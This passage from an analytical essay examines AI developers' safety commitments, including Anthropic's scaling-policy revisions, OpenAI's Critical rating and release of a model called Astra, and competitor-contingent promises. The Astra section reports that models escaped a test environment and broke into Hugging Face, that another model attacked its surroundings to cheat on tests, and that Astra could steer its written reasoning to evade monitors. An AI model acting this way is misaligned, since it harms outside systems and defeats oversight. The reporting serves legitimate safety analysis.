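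The exclusion may have been justified, because few employees would want to steal a model for terrorists and a trusted engineer is much harder to stop than an outsider. But Anthropic could have reached that conclusion at any time since 2023, and it published the change only when a release depended on the standard. If Karnofsky is right that the stricter goal was out of reach, the company's claim to meet ASL-3 probably relied on the narrower requirement rather than on any improvement in its security between May 13 and May 15.

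### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would always know the next set of requirements before it needed them. According to *Obsolete*, Anthropic originally promised that before it trained models at ASL-3, it would define both the ASL-4 capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to a threshold.

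Anthropic removed this promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, even though writing a definition takes far less work than building a safeguard. The revised policy did not specify the warning tests and still left most of the ASL-4 safeguards undefined.

When Obsolete asked about the change, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change and the board has to approve it. Obsolete first reported that the company's version history did not mention the removal. It later clarified that a marked-up copy linked from that page did discuss it, so the removal was public but easy to miss.

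By the time Claude Opus 4 came out, no promise to define ASL-4 was in force, so its release did not break one. But without such a promise, outsiders were less able to check Anthropic's announcement that it had "ruled out" that the model needed ASL-4. They could compare it with the policy's threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but not with a test and pass mark that Anthropic had chosen before it saw the results.

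Anthropic later said it had hoped to learn what the higher levels should contain as models improved, and to have governments' help by the time it was needed, but neither hope worked out well. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it judged that this would defeat their purpose. Strict definitions might have been impossible for one company to satisfy. In February 2026 it instead restructured the policy and removed the commitment to pause if its own safeguards fell short.

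### Goals too distant to guide the work

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new policy, describes how the old one affected Anthropic's planning. Staff understood ASL-4 to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, and perhaps similar protection against jailbreaks. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could plausibly be ready by then only if it paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

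The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared, and the promise no longer helped teams choose what to do next. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally, and he saw little benefit to the public in that. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

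This closely matches the four-option model. The pressure can affect sincere people too, because the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to decide what it means.

Karnofsky knew about the problem in 2023. He thought companies would push back on goals they could not reach, and that some of the goals might turn out to be reachable. He already doubted that anyone could secure model weights against states if powerful AI arrived soon. Still, he thought it useful to agree that such security was desirable, start working towards it and find another answer if time ran out. He did not expect people to treat the policies as firm promises that a company could hardly revise.

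### Karnofsky's rule for choosing targets

From these experiences, Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious target gets people to do more than they otherwise would, and an achievable one gives them something they can plan for. A robustly beneficial one will still look worth reaching after the company has learned more about the risks. He compares targeting the higher levels to a runner aiming for the world record in a 5-kilometre race and running more slowly than if he had aimed for his personal best.

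By this rule, resistance to jailbreaks was a fairly good target, because it was ambitious and Anthropic reached it. Karnofsky is less sure that it was robustly beneficial, since moderate protection on many subjects might have been worth more than strong protection on a few. ASL-3 security had two readings, an achievable one that was not very ambitious and an ambitious one that was out of reach. The security against state attackers that staff expected ASL-4 to require was not close to achievable.

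The main weakness of the rule is that a company can reach its target and leave most of the risk in place. Suppose Northmere, the invented developer, faces a 1 percent chance each year that criminals will steal its weights and a 20 percent chance that a state will. The chance of at least one theft is about 21 percent. If Northmere sets itself the achievable target of stopping the criminals, stops them completely and reports a success, the chance of theft is still 20 percent.

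Karnofsky can reply that promising to stop the state would not have helped either, if Northmere had no way to do it. That reply assumes that Northmere will keep developing its model. Karnofsky says Anthropic could have met the higher levels by pausing for long enough, but he thinks that is a bad idea because competitors would not pause too. "Achievable" therefore means achievable with the sacrifices the company is willing to make. People who think the danger justifies greater sacrifices will count more commitments as achievable, and the rule cannot settle that disagreement.

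Companies may also misjudge what they can achieve. Karnofsky acknowledges that the jailbreak target only later proved achievable, so a cautious planner in 2023 might have left it out. Optimistic planners promise too much. In version 2.2 of its policy, published in May 2025, Anthropic called its required safeguards, which included ASL-4 security, "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had started pushing to overhaul the policy three months earlier.

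Anthropic's current policy addresses the remaining risk with two lists. The first is a roadmap of goals the company thinks it can reach, chosen partly by asking relevant staff whether they are feasible. The second is a set of recommendations for what the whole industry would have to do to manage the risk adequately. Anthropic must discuss the gap between these recommendations and its own measures in its Risk Reports. This answers part of the objection, because readers can see that completing the roadmap does not mean a model is safe. The gap remains, however, and Karnofsky accepts that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

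### What OpenAI promised for Critical models

OpenAI set limits on model risk in December 2023, when no model was near them. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. The company would continue to develop a model only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below, and release it only if that score was "medium" or below. A model's cybersecurity risk was "critical", the level above "high", if it could, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects and turn them into working attacks. The same score applied if the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

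The second version of the framework, in April 2025, changed the first test to refer to "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software, so a model could reach Critical sooner. It also dropped the medium level and the rule that depended on it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group would review a model's safeguards, and the company's leaders would make the final decision.

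For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, noted that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI needed a response to such capabilities sixteen months later.

### How far OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those models. On August 7, OpenAI announced separately that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The table shows what stopped and what continued. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

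| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI tightened security in its research systems | Reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Some other research, under new controls |
| August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra | Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls | Astra work that met them |
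| August 18 | OpenAI described its new monitoring and security rules | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many smaller jobs awaiting stronger security | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| August 28 | The new requirements for the large run were in place | Some small experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| September 1 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparations for release |
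| September 3 | OpenAI released Astra | The most advanced cybersecurity functions, for most users | General use |

OpenAI paused some training but never stopped all development of Astra. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

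Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise applied. If it applied once the company could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it did not confirm the rating until September 1, or that it had specified safeguards on August 7, when it listed isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

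Both answers have weaknesses. A model that can attack well-defended systems is just as dangerous before anyone confirms its rating. The August list named types of control without saying how strong they had to be. OpenAI did not publish the outcomes its safeguards had to achieve until September 1, four days after it restarted the large training run. It may have settled on those outcomes internally before the restart, but outsiders could not check.

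It is also hard to know how much of the pause the framework caused. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and it might have tightened security after such an embarrassing failure even without a framework. The promise probably had more influence from August 7, when OpenAI extended its strictest controls to Astra because of the possible rating.

### The grounds for releasing Astra

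The evidence for the Critical rating came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which these experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard research tools, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that took control outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

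Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. It gave Astra 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. OpenAI chose the higher rating, although it could have used those results to argue for the lower one.

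That choice contrasts with the pressure Karnofsky felt over ASL-4, perhaps because the consequences were different. At Anthropic, crossing a higher threshold would have required security that the company could not build soon, whereas OpenAI could rate Astra Critical and release it two days later. OpenAI also stood to gain from showing what the model could do, because it was seeking customers for defensive security work, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI sees as a critical source of revenue. The rating may have been sincere, but it does not show that OpenAI would have accepted a rating that stopped the release.

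OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, added filters and gave only a small group of testers full access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to widen access to approved defenders later. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so it is less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise them. Four outside companies also tried to jailbreak the full system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that obtained help with attacks, and it added defences against them.

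OpenAI guarded against harmful actions by the model itself with training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious work. It tested the training with a trap based on the Hugging Face break-in, giving models very hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, Sol took that chance in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did.

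The monitoring evidence was weaker. In one test, OpenAI told models to control the form or content of their written reasoning, for example by thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases and Sol in 16.1 percent. A model with that much control could keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI replied that Astra had broken security rules less often than Sol when nobody asked it to misbehave, and that the company had seen no sign of Astra hiding complex plans in innocent-looking text.

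OpenAI updated the system card six days after the release to stress that a model with no observed failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere. Astra's output also contained more frequent mentions of possibly being in a test than Sol's did, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. The monitors can miss misconduct or react only after it has caused harm.

The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a fuller internal report, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary left out the details that might help attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a watchdog's separate allegation that the release broke state law, which OpenAI disputes.

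The published evidence reasonably suggests that Astra was better protected than Sol. It is less clear whether the protection was adequate for a model that could do much more damage. OpenAI had promised sufficient safeguards without saying beforehand what refusal or detection rate would be enough, so no test result could have shown that it had broken that promise.

### How distance affects a promise

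Whether the people responsible knew what to build next mattered more than the time between promise and deadline. Filters for dangerous questions and limits on outgoing data were hard to develop, but engineers could test a version, find its faults and improve it. Nobody at Anthropic had a comparable route to security against the most capable states. Time does not explain the different outcomes, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 twenty months after promising it and gave up its promise to define ASL-4 after eighteen. OpenAI rated a model Critical almost 33 months after first describing the level.

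OpenAI's experience does not show that developers can meet even a distant and undefined safety level when they have to.

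## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Karnofsky rejected a long pause largely because he expected Anthropic's rivals to keep going if Anthropic stopped. A developer that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence to less careful firms, so keeping a promise that once looked responsible can later look unwise. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 with this problem in mind, and made its strongest safeguards depend on what other developers do.

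### Why a careful developer might not stop alone

Suppose four developers are working on similar models. Northmere, the invented developer, has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, and its three rivals have a 4 percent chance each. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99 × 0.96³ ≈ 12.4 percent.

If Northmere stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 11.5 percent. But Northmere's customers and some of its engineers will probably move to its rivals, and the safety research it shared with them will end. If this raises each rival's chance to 4.5 percent, the total rises to 12.9 percent, and stopping has made the world slightly less safe.

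Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It calls this a collective action problem, meaning that no single firm can secure a good outcome alone, though it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is a game theory problem in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all held back.

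The argument depends on effects that are too small to measure. In the example, Northmere should stop if doing so would raise each rival's chance by less than about a third of a percentage point. Its directors would have to estimate that increase, knowing that a high enough estimate would let them keep selling their product. Any other developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can use the same argument. One critic of Anthropic's revision added that a developer stops being the cautious one if it speeds up to match a careless rival.

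A lone pause might also change what competitors do. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. Karnofsky is doubtful. He expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high, and he thinks a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to warn others, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

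### How the escape clause changed

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a developer may stop following its commitment. METR suggested one when it proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under METR's clause, a developer could keep building more capable models without the promised safeguards if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to everyone.

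METR wanted a developer using the clause to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate. A company that admitted this could expect resignations, lawsuits and hostile regulators, so it would be unlikely to use the clause just to avoid an inconvenient delay. But these consequences also gave it a reason to look for a less damaging way to avoid the delay, such as declaring that its model had not crossed the threshold.

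As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so a single careless rival at the frontier could have triggered it. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested similar wording, which would free a developer from its commitments if someone not bound by them was close to building more capable models.

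Karnofsky now thinks METR's version assumed too much about what tests would reveal. He would tone down its language about unacceptable and immediate risk, because a developer may never get clear evidence of either. His view fits Anthropic's experience assessing biological weapons risk, but softer language would also make the clause easier to invoke.

In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic does not promise its most demanding safeguards unconditionally, so the policy needs no escape clause for them. Williams and Freund say this reverses the starting point. The old policy started with a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match it. The new one starts with a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

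Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, include part of the admission that METR would have required. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish that comparison, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must approve the report. The public can read these admissions, whereas METR would have required them only for staff, directors and officials. But because Anthropic has not made a promise, it no longer has to say that it is setting one aside.

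### Anthropic's plan beside its advice to the industry

In one table, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same for models that help novices make known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously. They differ for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this second threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

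| Anthropic's plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|
| Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the likeliest routes to such a weapon | Make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Identify the most worrying routes, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them | Probably, make jailbreaks unreliable even for well-funded teams, and bring security roughly to RAND's SL4 |

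Anthropic's plan mostly lists work to do, while the recommendation describes a result, so the company could complete the work without achieving the result. For example, a state could steal the model weights, since the ASL-3 security standard was never meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. That matters for users of today's models, but it is less reassuring about early commitment, because only those promises made the policy more than a description of current practice.

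Anthropic also dropped a promise that might soon have applied. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but it was no longer obliged to do such work for models at that level of ability.

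By July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3 four times. The April 2 revision made explicit that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. A second revision that month let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, guaranteed the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. The guarantee had previously covered all regular-clearance staff, who now get a lightly redacted version. The same version also adjusted the threshold for automated research, on which most of the competitor commitments depend.

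### Three situations and what each requires

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that applies only if rival developers take comparable precautions or are clearly behind. Anthropic makes three related promises in an appendix:

- Anthropic is in the lead. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
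- Competitors have strong safeguards. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could introduce something as good at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay anything.

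A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems set to accelerate further. Anthropic decided in July not to count a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown from other causes. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering either promise to delay.

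A developer in the lead has only as much time as its lead provides. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Northmere were four months ahead and needed 24 months to protect its weights against states, the promise would require it to wait no more than four months. It could then proceed with at least 20 months of work unfinished. The promise could give Northmere time to finish a safeguard that was nearly ready, but not the years that Karnofsky thought the highest levels might take.

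When several companies are close together and one is careless, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic intended this, because it thinks a lone pause does the most harm in that situation. But the company therefore promises least when the total risk may be greatest. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' model, the developers who punished cheats raced unsafely against anyone who refused to pledge.

The third promise may matter sooner, since it covers models of any ability. But outsiders would find it hard to enforce, because Anthropic decides what counts as a significant effort and has set no deadline for matching a rival.

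### Whether a developer can check the condition itself

A developer can tell whether it is in the lead only if it knows what its rivals have built but not released. Judging whether those rivals are careful also requires details of their security that they have good reasons to hide. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

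Published reports would help less than one might expect. Suppose Northmere initially gives each of three rivals an even chance of having adequate safeguards. A rival with adequate safeguards publishes a convincing case for them 80 percent of the time, and a rival without them manages to do so 30 percent of the time. When Northmere reads a convincing case, it should raise its estimate for that rival to

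(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73 percent.

If all three rivals publish convincing cases, the chance that they all have adequate safeguards is only about 38 percent, assuming the rivals are independent of each other. Northmere could honestly conclude that it lacks strong evidence and that the commitment doesn't apply.

Reversing the starting point has its largest effect here. Under the 2024 escape clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it had grounds for thinking that a rival was careless, so it stayed bound if it knew too little about its rivals. Under version 3, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that they are behind, so the same ignorance now means it doesn't have to delay. If Anthropic misjudged its rivals, outsiders would struggle to prove it, because they would need inside information about several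 companies at once.

Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In June, the company described a credible slowdown as one in which several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions and could each verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

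The means of checking hardly exist yet. In a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), AI company staff wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Antitrust authorities might also not allow companies to coordinate a slowdown, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted after Amodei called for a slower pace in September and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly supported him.

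A developer acting alone could still make its condition easier to check. Northmere could name the rivals it compares itself with, describe the evidence it would accept, and report every six months whether it has that evidence. Anthropic has to publish a comparison with competitors only when it uses one to justify going ahead despite a high industry-wide risk. It does not have to explain why a commitment that depends on competitors has not taken effect.

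### Goals that Anthropic grades in public

The promises Anthropic makes regardless of what its rivals do are mostly modest, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. For improvements, it relies on the nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which have target dates. Anthropic can change these goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it. The table shows the status of the goals as of October 19, 2026.

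| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2; their later goals broadly achieved |
| Study how long to keep customers' data in order to detect misuse | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29; no further goal set |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete on July 8 |
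| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Improve many areas of internal security | July 1, 2027 | Open, with new goals added |

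The jailbreak goal produced the clearest success. In February Anthropic committed to comparing its own findings with those of the people it pays to report jailbreaks, and said it had only "moderate confidence" of matching them. It reports the result in *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions. An automated system tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions from models protected by three generations of filters. Across the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, where the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the test and judged the result itself, but it had told readers in advance what it would compare.

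The constitution goal fared worst. Claude's constitution describes the character and principles that Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic kept the published version up to date and assessed its models against it, but tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping the check was sensible, but Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after it was due and had not yet chosen a replacement.

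Anthropic also moved one deadline in a way that supports the case for flexible goals. It had planned a security project to simulate working under extreme precautions, such as isolated networks. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy caused the company to neglect that kind of work. When the project ended, Anthropic disclosed that it had given little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan.

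The archive keeps the old wording and dates, so readers can see each of these changes, unlike changes to a Security Target under Common Criteria. The record is still weak evidence that the roadmap makes the company work harder, because Anthropic had been "highly confident" of meeting both April goals. And its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027, although Anthropic thinks its systems might be able to automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year.

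### Whether the old promise was wise

Critics and defenders of version 3 often argue about different things. Someone can think that the old promise was a mistake and also that Anthropic wronged people by dropping it.

Karnofsky wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of cost to the business. He wants this for the sake of safety, not the business itself. He fears that staff will follow the letter of requirements they think unreasonable but ignore their purpose, and that costly rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a major aim of the 2023 proposals, which were meant to speed up work on safeguards, test ideas for regulation and build agreement about the risks.

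One reply was that at least one company should have to prove its models safe, because if none did, releasing models without proof would become standard practice and later regulators would find it harder to demand more. Williams and Freund similarly worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also note that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The old policy therefore had some of the effect its designers wanted, even though Anthropic later gave up the policy's central promise.

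The promise was probably wise for ASL-3, which engineers could work towards, but the same promise was probably unwise for levels that one company could reach only by pausing for years. Anthropic could have said prominently from the start that the promise depended on what competitors did. It would have received somewhat less credit for boldness in 2023 but avoided much of the anger in 2026.

### Whether people could reasonably rely on it

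Readers had grounds to see the old policy as either a firm promise or a conditional one. Anthropic called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But the board could approve changes, and a footnote contained an escape clause, so a careful reader could have worked out that the promise was conditional.

People who spoke to Anthropic's staff may have heard a firmer commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit that hosts online discussion of AI safety, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. He says that when he asked about an older, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, employees replied that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. According to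 Habryka, some said Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but none said it applied only if rivals adopted something similar. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him he found clear and consistent.

Other critics had also expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to remove the if-then structure itself. Some said that people had chosen jobs because of the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the revision broke promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

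Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He thinks there is probably some truth in the complaints, but has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Habryka's account is fairly specific, though it is one person's recollection of private conversations. Critics had also quoted earlier remarks by another defender of the policy. He argued that he had said only that the text made the conditions for a pause clear, which was true, and not that the text would never change. Habryka answered that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

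Anthropic did not use its escape clause, which would have obliged it to press the US government for action. Instead it changed the policy, as the policy's own rules allowed. People who relied on the document alone should have expected that possibility. People have a stronger complaint if employees assured them that the company had bound itself, and they can reasonably give less weight to its next promise. Williams and Freund largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they think the company will have to rebuild trust by following the new policy.

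### Whether the new form is better

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think the loss is smaller than it looks.

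The incentive they describe remains. Anthropic can still justify a risky model by arguing that it adds little to the danger from rivals' models, and it still writes that argument itself. Version 3 does require Anthropic to publish the argument in a report and, where it is decisive, to present it to the board and the trust. Risk Reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other leading developer covered such models in as structured a way. They warn, however, that people will be less alarmed by a report in which a company admits high risk but defends deployment than they would be by a pause.

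Anthropic could also have promised more. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before the release of any model above a set level of capability. Neither commitment would weaken the company's competitive position much, so the collective action problem doesn't justify leaving them out.

Late in 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although no promise clearly required it to. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused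 the general release of new advanced models. The delay counts against the view that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible. However, six weeks is far shorter than the pause Anthropic feared under the old policy, and Anthropic's main rivals had publicly backed a slower pace two months earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognise such a situation and then stop. Unless Anthropic names the evidence that would change its mind, outsiders will not be able to tell when the promise applies.

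## How often early commitments are kept, weakened or dropped

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite drew attention because it removed a well-known promise, but it was one revision by one company. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how such promises fare in general. It collects the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compares consecutive versions commitment by commitment. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Twelve pairs of versions gave 710 commitment instances, each either traced from the older text to the newer one or found only in the newer text.

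Zhu counted about 540 commitments in the older versions. In the next version, about 43 percent of them were weakened, removed or moved to another document, 14 percent were strengthened, and the other 43 percent were materially unchanged. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who was responsible for it, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result.

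Zhu's headline figure of 75 percent leaves out unchanged commitments. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated one. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and with those included, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes. Someone who relied on an old promise will care most about the 43 percent. It is harder to say whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because counting gives a new promise to publish a report the same weight as a lost promise to pause.

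Revisions also varied widely in how much they changed. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, from version 2.2 to 3.0, weakened, removed or relocated 56 of 69 commitments. Meta's 2026 revision did the same to 11 of 49 and added 57 new ones. Anthropic's next update, from 3.0 to 3.1, made only five material changes to a document with 61 commitments. The twelve pairs exclude that update and four other Anthropic revisions, all smaller than the 2026 rewrite, so a routine update probably changes less than the averages suggest.

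### Changes that developers did not announce

A weakened commitment may reflect something the developer learned, as when Anthropic dropped a safety buffer that the science could not support. A developer that learned something can explain the change, so Zhu also checked whether each material change appeared in the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the type of commitment, without saying what happened to it. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

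strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

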